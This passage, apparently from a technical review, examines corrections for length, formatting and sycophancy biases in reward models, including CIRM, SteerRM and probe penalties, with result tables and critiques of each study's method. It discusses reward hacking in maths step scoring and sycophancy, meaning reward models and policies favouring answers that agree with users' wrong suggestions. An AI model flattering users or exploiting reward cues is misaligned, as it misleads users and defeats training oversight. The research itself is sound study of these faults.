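The selected neurons are in early layers, where length is easiest to read, but those layers may not be where length starts to affect the score. The neurons were selected for their correlation with the cue, without regard to the reward. Later neurons may combine length with other properties, and would then correlate less with length alone even if they mattered more to the verdict. Later layers can also measure length again from the text, so holding early neurons fixed may not remove it. To test the location, one could hold the same number of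 neurons fixed at different depths, with random neurons for comparison, and see which set changes the preference for length most.

#### How far each correction moves the preference

Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with the length penalty and local regression. The table's first two columns give accuracy on RewardBench pairs where the better response is longer or shorter. The RM-Bench columns use the Easy split, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and the Hard split, where the wrong answer does. All figures are percentages.

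| Reward model and correction | Better one is longer | Better one is shorter | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 89.9 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, length penalty | 88.1 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM, local regression | 90.6 | 88.4 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM, CIRM | 90.2 | 89.4 | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX | 95.1 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
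| FsfairX, length penalty | 93.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX, local regression | 93.5 | 86.0 | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 95.3 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Local regression shrank GRM's gap between Easy and Hard from 41 points to less than 3. With FsfairX it overcorrected, and the model then did 20 points better on Hard than on Easy. The penalty reduced the gap in both models without reversing it.

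CIRM avoids the trade-off between the two kinds of pair, as Shinoda and colleagues stress, but mostly because it changes little. It moved no figure in the table by more than two points, and on FsfairX the difference between Easy and Hard grew slightly. The penalty and the regression lowered FsfairX's accuracy by 1.7 points where the better response was longer, and raised it by seven to eight points where the better response was shorter. FsfairX's overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.7% to about 90% with either the penalty or the regression, and to 86.8% with CIRM.

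The same difference appeared when the reward models labelled training data. Shinoda and colleagues had them score five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and took the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a preference pair. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was longer.

| Correction | GRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 63.2 |
| Length penalty | 25.7 | 41.1 |
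| Local regression | 52.7 | 41.7 |
| CIRM | 51.7 | 63.4 |

CIRM lowered the share in GRM but not in FsfairX, where it went from 63.19% to 63.35%. Shinoda and colleagues attribute this to the small number of neurons edited in FsfairX. Either way, FsfairX's preference for length didn't depend on the thousand neurons that correlated best with length, at least not on them alone. The penalty overcorrected in GRM, making it prefer the shorter response three times out of four.

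#### Policies trained on the corrected labels

Shinoda and colleagues then used DPO to train two policies on these pairs. The table shows the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for Llama 3 8B, in percent, with and without an adjustment for length.

| Reward model and correction | Win rate, adjusted | Win rate, plain | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 37.5 | 47.5 | 2,193 |
| GRM, length penalty | 44.5 | 40.2 | 1,571 |
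| GRM, local regression | 39.8 | 47.6 | 2,119 |
| GRM, CIRM | 41.9 | 50.1 | 2,201 |
| FsfairX | 37.8 | 49.7 | 2,368 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 44.0 | 46.9 | 1,881 |
| FsfairX, local regression | 43.1 | 47.1 | 1,929 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 39.5 | 51.2 | 2,345 |

The penalty gave the highest adjusted win rates but the lowest plain ones, because its policies wrote much shorter answers. CIRM raised both rates, and it matched or beat a reward model with 70 billion parameters, whose labels gave 40.6% and 49.6%, except on the adjusted win rate with FsfairX. With Gemma 2 9B as the policy, CIRM again raised both rates when FsfairX supplied the labels, but with GRM's labels the plain rate fell slightly.

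CIRM's gains on Llama don't seem to come from removing length bias, since the answers stayed about as long as before. Some of the gains may be due to chance. When Shinoda and colleagues left out the neurons for exclamation marks, which are only 100 of FsfairX's 2.2 million, the adjusted win rate dropped from 39.5% to 37.1%, below the result with no correction. A drop that large from so few neurons suggests that separate training runs can easily differ by two points.

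Gemma policies trained on GRM's labels also used more exclamation marks after either score-level correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this kind of shift from one cue to another, of which this is a small example.

### When the longer answer is better

Removing all correlation between score and length can make a reward model worse, because people sometimes prefer a longer answer for good reason. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for corrections made during training in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They trained reward models from Vicuna 7B, an open language model, on WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between answers to questions. One correction balances the training data by length. Another, ODIN, trains one score head for length and another for quality, and keeps only the quality score.

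| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with length | Errors where people preferred the longer answer (%) | Errors on other pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2 | 0.51 | 19 | 64 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | −0.11 | 44 | 37 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | −0.07 | 45 | 39 |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2 | −0.02 | 30 | 47 |

Both corrections removed the preference for length, but errors more than doubled on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. Some of that increase is unavoidable. A model that always picked the longer answer would make no errors on those pairs, so the standard model's 19% error rate there is low partly because of its bias. The drop of three to four points in overall accuracy is better evidence that the corrections also discarded useful information.

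Bu and colleagues' own method, in the last row, keeps the length score but lets the prompt decide how much it counts:

*r* = *s*_quality + *g*(prompt) × *s*_length

The model can then reward a longer answer when the prompt asks for an explanation from scratch, without having to do so for a factual question. The weight *g* plays a role similar to ArmoRM's gate. During training, one penalty discourages any correlation between the quality score and length, and another keeps the two heads' weight vectors at right angles.

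This was the only one of the three corrections that improved accuracy, though by just one point. It also gave the best policy after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred that policy's answers in 37% of comparisons with the standard policy, preferred the standard policy's in 28%, and judged the rest ties. The policy trained with balanced data won 25% and lost 45%, and its answers averaged less than half the length of the standard policy's.

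Better training pairs could also teach a model when length matters. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate response pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity. Such pairs could rule out the length-only reward direction in the first section's example.

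## How does formatting enter the score, and can it be taken out?

Reward models tend to score an answer higher if it has Markdown headings, bold text or lists. Sun and colleagues measured this preference in six open reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, then tried to remove it with an edit called SteerRM. The table gives percent accuracy on RM-Bench before and after the edit. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy, the wrong answer does in Hard, and neither does in Normal.

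| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (first version) | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| Allen Institute, from base model | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| Allen Institute, from chat model | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
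| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

Before the edit, the models scored 84% to 92% on Easy but only 34% to 54% on Hard.

Markdown accounts for only part of that gap. Liu and colleagues created the three styles in RM-Bench by having GPT-4o remove the markup from detailed Markdown answers and then summarise the result. Correct answers in the chat section average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 in concise form. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), two of the three Hard comparisons pair a concise correct answer with a detailed wrong one, so they largely test length. The third compares plain text with Markdown, but it doesn't isolate formatting either. On safety prompts, correct answers average 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without, so GPT-4o must have removed much more than markup.

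*BiasReducer* (2026) adds a test based on human votes instead of rewritten answers. It uses pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much Markdown, so it also tests length and Markdown together.

A small share of biased training pairs is enough to create a preference for formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment that added two kinds of misleading pair to a clean dataset. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the label favoured a bold response over an identical one without bold text, and in 1.4% it favoured a response formatted as a list. A standard reward model trained on this data preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. A likely reason is that the bold pairs differ only in their markup, so the network can lower its loss on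 them only by rewarding markup. If formatting doesn't predict the label in the remaining pairs, they do little to counteract this. Filtering the data reduced the preference but also substantially lowered accuracy on RewardBench.

### How SteerRM finds and removes formatting features

SteerRM needs pairs of texts that differ only in formatting. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write a question and a Markdown answer, then remove the markup without changing the words. After filtering, they kept 500 pairs, split equally between chat, reasoning, maths and code.

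The reward model then processes both versions of each answer. Llama Scope, a published set of sparse autoencoders, splits the hidden state at each token into 131,072 features per layer. Sun and colleagues average each feature's activity in each version over all tokens except special ones such as the end marker. They then subtract the plain version's average from the Markdown version's, which gives 500 differences per feature.

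A good candidate has a large difference that stays about the same from pair to pair. The method ranks features by

μ / (σ² + ε)

where μ is the mean of the 500 differences, σ² is their variance and ε is a small constant. It first rescales the means and variances to run from 0 to 1 across all layers. A feature with a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1 ranks above one with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.4, because 3 is more than 2. The top ten features go on the removal list.

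When the reward model scores a new text, the autoencoder encodes the hidden states in each layer that has a listed feature, usually three to five layers. The program sets the listed features to zero, decodes the rest, and replaces the original hidden states with the decoded ones at every ordinary token in the prompt and response. Special tokens keep their original states. This adds 10% to 15% to the computation needed for scoring and requires no retraining.

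The published examples suggest that the features respond to markup. One in layer 0 is active on double asterisks in any context, and one in layer 3 is active on bold text. But some also respond to content that often comes with markup. A layer 1 feature is active on headings and code blocks in software documentation, and GPT-4o-mini described it as representing installation instructions. Setting such a feature to zero could remove some information about the subject of the text.

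### What the edit changed

On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 points to just under 30, so most of it remained. Length probably explains much of the remaining gap. Removing Markdown features should do little when a concise answer is compared with a detailed one and both are in plain text, and in a Gemma-based reward model, correcting for length alone almost closed the gap. Separate results for the three Hard comparisons would show whether SteerRM's gains come from the two that involve Markdown, but Sun and colleagues report only the combined result.

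The edit also worked on a different architecture. In a two-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma 2, Hard rose from 39.1% to 44.8%, Easy fell from 87.6% to 83.3%, and Normal barely changed.

The size of the gain depends on which features are chosen. When Sun and colleagues used 100 pairs to choose the features for Skywork's model, six of the ten were the same as before, but accuracy on Hard rose by 1.4 points instead of 9.2. With 1,000 pairs, nine of the ten were the same and the gain was 6.8 points. Sun and colleagues call the results comparable from 100 pairs upwards, which is true of average accuracy but not of accuracy on Hard.

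Two useful controls are also missing. One would rebuild the hidden states without setting any feature to zero, to isolate the effect of reconstruction error. In layers 0 to 9, rebuilding alone changed the reward model's score by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. The other would remove ten random features. Without these controls, it's unclear how much of the change in accuracy comes from the chosen features. Subtracting only those features' contributions from the original hidden state would avoid the reconstruction error.

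#### Politeness

Sun and colleagues also tested politeness, using 200 plain-text pairs from the maths and code sections of RM-Bench. They used GPT-4.1 mini to add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers, which lowered the accuracy of Skywork's model from 65.5% to 61.0%. Removing politeness features, found with the same procedure, raised it to 66.0%.

These differences come from nine or ten pairs. Sun and colleagues also don't report how the edited model did on the original pairs, so the edit may have helped for reasons other than politeness.

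#### Using one model's features on another

Finally, they removed the ten features found in Skywork's model from the other five models. The table compares average accuracy on RM-Bench, in percent.

| Reward model | No edit | Own features removed | Skywork's features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 69.5 | 69.1 | 67.3 |
| URM | 70.5 | 70.8 | 71.1 |
| Allen Institute, from base model | 69.9 | 69.2 | 64.9 |
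| Allen Institute, from chat model | 70.1 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| Tulu 3 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 60.0 |

Accuracy on Hard rose in all five, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that the models share an encoding of formatting. QRM and URM are weak evidence for this, because their developers built them from versions of Skywork's model.

Four of the five models became less accurate overall. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy and from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal. Style can't explain the drop on Normal, so the edit must have damaged Tulu's judgement of content. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu uses these features to assess clarity or structure. A developer would have to choose and test features separately for each reward model.

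### Is formatting encoded in the first layers?

Most of the 100 highest-ranked formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the models encode formatting bias there. But they searched only layers 0 to 9 of 32. The autoencoders reconstructed the hidden states poorly in later layers, so the search couldn't have found formatting features there.

They attribute the poor reconstruction to reward training, which would make the later layers differ from those of the base model on which Llama Scope was trained. But their appendix reports that the reconstruction error on the reward model closely matches the error on the base model, so the problem seems to lie in the autoencoders or in how the experiment applied them.

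The ranking formula may also favour early layers. If one layer's features behave just like another's but have activities ten times as large, their means are ten times as large and their variances a hundred times as large, so their rank scores are about a tenth as high. Rescaling all layers together doesn't correct this. Hidden states usually grow with depth, so if feature activities do too, later layers would rank lower even if they encoded formatting equally well.

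One would also expect to find markup in early layers, because an asterisk is already in the input. As with CIRM's length neurons, finding it there doesn't show where the network starts to reward it.

Because the edit removes early markup detectors, it may work much like deleting the markup from the text before scoring. Deleting the markup is an obvious baseline because it would need no autoencoder and almost no extra compute, but Sun and colleagues didn't test it. With either approach, a reward model can no longer properly reward formatting when a user asks for a table or a list.

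### Was the comparison with raw subtraction fair?

Sun and colleagues argue that dictionary features are necessary. As a comparison, they computed the average difference between the hidden states of Markdown and plain answers in each target layer, and subtracted it from every text's hidden states:

*h*′ = *h* − *d*, where *d* = mean of Markdown states − mean of plain states

This reduced average accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. Skywork's model scored 20.8% on Easy and 81.5% on Hard, so it now strongly favoured plainer answers. URM changed in the same way. Three of the other models scored near chance on every split. Sun and colleagues conclude that the average difference mixes formatting with information about quality.

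The collapse could have happened without any such mixing, because the method subtracts the same vector, the average difference, from every text, formatted or not. Suppose the hidden state along one direction is 3 for a Markdown answer and 1 for a plain one, and later layers carry these values forward unchanged. The average difference is then 2.

| Edit | Markdown answer | Plain answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
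| None | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Subtract the difference in one layer | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Subtract it in each of ten layers | −17 | −19 | 2 |
| Null-space projection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the same vector from every text's state leaves the gap between the texts unchanged, however often it is done. But when the subtraction is repeated in several layers, its effect accumulates, because the residual stream carries each subtraction forward. This pushes the states far outside the range that later layers normally receive, and those layers can then change the ranking unpredictably. Projection avoids this by removing only as much of the formatting component as each text's state contains.

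Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives another reason to be careful about the strength of an edit. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task, but towards an unrelated task when added together. He optimised the vectors to do this, so the results show only that it is possible, not that it is typical. The problem applies to edits followed by non-linear layers, including SteerRM's. It mostly doesn't apply to a projection just before a linear score head, where the effect on the score is known exactly.

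A fairer comparison would project out the formatting direction in a single layer and tune how much of it to remove. Fein and colleagues' projections on the final hidden state lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point, so direction-based edits don't have to damage the model. But those projections didn't target formatting, and no published study appears to have compared projection with SteerRM on the same formatting test. A benchmark on Gemma 2, an ordinary language model, found that differences of means were among the best ways to detect concepts, and that dictionary features weren't competitive at detection or steering.

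### Dictionary features in models that score reasoning steps

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies dictionary features to process reward models, which score each step of a maths solution. The policy proposes several next steps, the reward model scores them, and the search keeps the four highest-scoring partial solutions. A wrong step with a high score can therefore push out a correct one.

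They trained autoencoders on the reward models' own hidden states, using about 18,000 solutions, rather than reusing an existing feature dictionary. They then labelled high-scoring but mathematically wrong steps as reward hacking and all other steps as normal. For each feature, they used a *t*-test to compare its average activity in the two groups, and flagged it as suspect if the *t*-value was above 4 or below −4.

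The method doesn't set suspect features to zero. It scores the step with each value the feature commonly takes, and averages the results according to how common each value is:

*r*′ = Σ *P*(*z*) × *r*(step with the feature set to *z*)

Suppose a feature is 0 in 60% of steps, 2 in 30% and 4 in 10%, and one step scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 when the feature is set to these values. The step's adjusted score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.6. If the feature was originally 4, the score drops from 0.9 to 0.6. Here the score rises by 0.1 for each unit of the feature. If that held for every step, averaging would rank steps exactly as setting the feature to zero does.

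Song and colleagues tested two reward models with three policies each. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, the harder benchmark, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on grade-school problems. Accuracy improved in all 12 combinations of reward model, policy and benchmark. Adjusting the suspect features lowered the scores of reward-hacking steps by about 0.04 on average and left normal steps almost unchanged, while adjusting random features had little effect on either.

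This is decent evidence that the adjustment helps the search, but much weaker evidence that it removes a preference for style. The labels depend on correctness and score, so a suspect feature could reflect anything common in convincing mistakes, such as a particular kind of algebra. Song and colleagues don't identify what their features represent. About 3,600 features are active at once in the layer whose training they describe, compared with 34 to 50 in the layers SteerRM uses. Each of their features is therefore less likely to have a simple meaning.

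The labels may also be unreliable. The appendix presents two more solutions, one about a hyperbola and one about the roots of a polynomial, as examples of reward hacking. Both are correct as printed, but the accompanying text describes errors, such as a missing minus sign, that don't appear in them.

### Where along the text each edit acts

Methods that remove spurious features differ in where they act as well as in what they change.

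| Method | What it changes | Tokens | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | One direction | Last token | After the final layer |
| CIRM | 1,900 or 21,500 neurons, depending on the model | Last token | Mostly early layers |
| SteerRM | Ten dictionary features | All except special tokens | Layers 0–9 |

SteerRM doesn't edit the end marker's hidden state, although the model usually computes the score from it. Edits to the other tokens affect the score only when later attention layers carry information from those tokens to the end marker. If attention in layer 1 has already carried information about bold text to the end marker, removing a feature from the other tokens in layer 3 won't erase it.

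CIRM has the opposite limitation. It leaves the hidden states at the asterisks unchanged, so later layers can still collect information from them. This may partly explain why it changed RM-Bench results so little, even though Shinoda and colleagues also targeted bold text.

An edit after the final layer acts on formatting information whichever route it took. But by then the network may have combined it with information about content quality, and a single direction may not separate the two. To compare these positions, one could remove the same amount of formatting information at the ordinary tokens, at the last token, and at both, and measure how the gap between Easy and Hard changes each time.

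### Could single neurons replace dictionary features?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, a view that several 2026 studies challenge. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as dictionary features do.

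*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata calls this figure preliminary and notes that it depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in a related model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons still had several unrelated jobs.

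*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds the name "John" when it is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

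Others doubt that this makes whole networks easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

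Editing a reward model requires far less than a full understanding of it. Each feed-forward neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so its direct contribution to the score has the same form as a dictionary feature's. But the neuron is part of the network, so a developer could switch it off without rebuilding the rest of the hidden state. This would avoid reconstruction error, one of SteerRM's main uncertainties.

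In tests on ordinary language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons' output vectors steer behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Switching off neurons can leave formatting information in place, because the initial vector of an asterisk token identifies it as an asterisk before any neuron acts, and attention can carry that information onwards. SteerRM's autoencoders read the whole residual stream, including what remains of the initial vector, so they can remove information that no neuron added.

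CIRM mostly changed attention queries, while the recent claims concern feed-forward neurons, so it doesn't settle whether editing those neurons would work. No published study appears to have switched off feed-forward neurons that respond to markup, at the tokens where the markup occurs, and measured the effect on a reward model's score.

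## Why is agreement with the user harder to remove?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of being right. In reward models, researchers usually measure a narrow form of it. They add a suggested answer to the user's question, such as "I think the answer is 12", and check whether a response that agrees gets the higher score. Users are often right, so rewarding agreement is a fault only when it makes the reward model score the user's wrong answer above the correct one.

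Fein and colleagues ran this test on the same five reward models and four question sets they had used to test hedging. They kept only the questions on which a model scored the correct option highest when the user suggested no answer. The table shows the percentage of those questions on which each model then preferred the answer the user suggested.

| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
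|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |

An ideal model would score 0 in the first column and 100 in the second. The last two models both start from Llama 3.1 8B, but the Allen Institute's model agreed with wrong suggestions almost twice as often, so the base model alone doesn't determine the bias.

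DeBERTa's second figure points to a problem with the test. Fein and colleagues selected questions that every model ranked correctly without a suggestion. Naming the correct answer shouldn't make a model less accurate, yet DeBERTa then got about 40% of the questions wrong. Some of its original rankings were probably lucky, and any change to the prompt could have upset them. The same instability may explain part of its agreement with wrong suggestions. This matters less for the Allen Institute's model, which still ranked almost all the questions correctly when the user named the right answer.

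### Projecting out the agreement direction

Fein and colleagues built a probe for agreement from questions with a suggested answer, pairing a response that gave that answer with one that gave a different answer. They then projected out the probe's direction, as they had for length.

The next table shows percentage agreement before and after the edit, averaged with equal weight across the four question sets. The first column again covers questions the model ranked correctly without help, and the second covers questions it originally got wrong, where a correct suggestion could fix the ranking.

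| Reward model | Agrees with wrong suggestion | Agrees with right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |

After the edit, harmful agreement fell by about 6 points across the five models, and helpful agreement fell by about 24. On maths questions, the Allen Institute's model agreed with wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%).

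Some of the loss of helpful agreement is unavoidable. If a model ranks the answers to a question wrongly on its own and gets them right only by deferring to the user, removing deference brings back the error. A perfect edit would restore the model's unaided ranking and bring both columns to zero. The actual edit left much of the harmful agreement in place, so it must have missed some of the deference, damaged the model's judgement of correctness, or both.

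Removing the agreement direction does this kind of damage if it overlaps with the direction for correctness, as in the earlier example with length and accuracy. Suppose a correct answer adds (1, 0) to the hidden state, agreement adds (0.6, 0.8), and the reward direction is (1, 1). Correctness then raises the score by 1 point and agreement raises it by 1.4. Projecting out the agreement direction changes the reward direction to (0.16, −0.12). Agreement then no longer affects the score, but correctness raises it by only 0.16 points.

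Other properties of the responses also affect the gap between their scores. Suppose these properties add 0.5 points to the gap or subtract 0.5 from it with equal probability, both before and after the edit. The table shows the gap as the correct response's score minus the wrong one's.

| User suggests | Gap before | Correct response wins | Gap after | Correct response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
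| The wrong answer | −0.4 ± 0.5 | 50% | 0.16 ± 0.5 | 50% |
| The right answer | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 100% | 0.16 ± 0.5 | 50% |

The edit completely removes the reward for agreement, but the model still agrees with wrong suggestions half the time because correctness now counts for too little to outweigh everything else. Its agreement with right suggestions also falls, from 100% to 50%.

### Can a classifier tell the two kinds of agreement apart?

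A more precise edit would need a direction that separates agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones. Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to find one in the final hidden state. On the scale used for length, where 0.5 is guessing, the classifier scored 0.49 for DeBERTa, 0.57 to 0.61 for three other models, and 0.77 for Skywork's Qwen 8B. Skywork's model also agreed with wrong suggestions least often. This fits the idea that sycophancy is worse when the two kinds of agreement look alike in the hidden state, but five models are too few to establish it.

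The final hidden state may still contain information about correctness despite the low figures. The score is a nearly linear function of that state, and Skywork's Qwen 8B used it to reject about three quarters of wrong suggestions. However, the score only has to rank responses to the same prompt, while the classifier needs one threshold for all prompts. A classifier trained on the difference between two responses to the same prompt would be a fairer test.

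### Does the reward direction contain agreement?

Nadaf compared an agreement direction with the reward direction in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which is older than the Skywork models above. Nadaf computed a direction for each of six concepts by averaging the difference between the hidden states of positive and negative examples. The cosine measures how closely a concept direction lines up with the reward direction, from −1 to 1. The slope is the change in score per unit of the concept direction added to the hidden state.

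Nadaf also scored a few hand-made pairs of responses that differ mainly in one trait. The last column gives the average difference in score divided by its standard deviation, and a negative value means the model penalised the trait.

| Concept | Cosine | Slope | Related test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | Flattering agreement with a false claim: −5.82 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | Longer text: −1.13 |
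| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | – |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | – |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | Authoritative tone: −2.08 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | – |

Agreement has the highest cosine, yet the model strongly penalised sycophancy in the test pairs. Nadaf's explanation is that the model rewards agreement on substance, which often means being correct, and penalises flattery.

A simpler explanation is that the six directions share a component unrelated to their labels. Confidence and hedging are opposites, so their cosines should have opposite signs, but both are positive. If the two directions consist of a shared part plus exactly opposite specific parts, the shared part contributes (0.261 + 0.245) / 2 = 0.253 to each cosine, and the specific part adds or subtracts only 0.008. The shared part could be anything the positive examples have in common, such as better writing. A distinction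 between substance and flattery also wouldn't explain why the signs for verbosity and confidence conflict with their test pairs.

The slopes add little evidence beyond the cosines. Each slope is about 2.9 times its cosine, as expected when a vector is added just before a linear score head.

The test pairs are weak evidence too, because only two of them test sycophancy. Score differences of −4 and −3 would give the same effect size as differences of −0.4 and −0.3, so a large effect size may only mean that the two differences were similar. ArmoRM's effect size of −11.92 also came from two pairs. Its cosines were all between −0.06 and 0.08, but Nadaf again averaged its 19 objectives equally instead of using the gate's weights.

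### A penalty from 2024

An earlier method added a penalty to the score and left the hidden state alone. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on a reward model's middle-layer hidden states to produce a sycophancy score *S*. The new reward is

*r*′ = *r* − λ*S*

They set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward among answers to the same prompt.

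An early version of the probe, trained only on questions of opinion, classified all agreement as sycophantic. To separate good agreement from bad, Papadatos and Freedman added questions with known answers and labelled a response as sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant were wrong. They used about 400 examples in total, from four datasets.

They tested the penalty on feedback about poems. The policy, OpenChat-3.5, commented on each poem once after the user said they liked it, once after the user said they disliked it, and once with no opinion given. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback after each opinion was more positive than the feedback with no opinion given. The *positivity gap* is how often this happened when the user liked the poem minus how often it happened when the user disliked it. A policy that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap near zero.

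Papadatos and Freedman then used best-of-N selection with up to 32 answers. With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the gap grew with N under the original reward and shrank under the penalised one. With Starling-RM, which has seven billion parameters, the gap shrank under both rewards, but faster under the penalised one. Selecting from more answers therefore doesn't always increase sycophancy, even without the penalty.

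These results are consistent with the failed projection, because a test on poems, which have no correct rating, can't show whether helpful agreement survived. One of the four training datasets also contained feedback on poems that users said they liked or disliked, so the probe had already learned from examples much like the test.

### Where the preference comes from

#### Preference data

If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to prefer those answers too. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues measured this tendency in three datasets of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to rate how far each response agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to classify the user's claim as valid, invalid or one of several intermediate types. In a check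 on 299 responses, the language model's judgment of whether a response agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human raters 92% of the time.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
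| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of pairs, less in 24.9%, and equally in the rest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena is a clear exception, because the preference there was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones.

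Even with appropriate labels, a reward model could learn to reward agreement in general. If most users in the data are right, agreement and correctness usually occur together, as accuracy and length do in the first section's example. Training could then produce the overlapping directions in the example above. Training pairs in which the user is wrong and the correct response disagrees would help separate agreement from correctness.

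Language models used as graders can also introduce a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a grader favour agreement. They then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Among values drawn at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it, so the result applies to certain instructions and not to graders in general.

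#### Training stage

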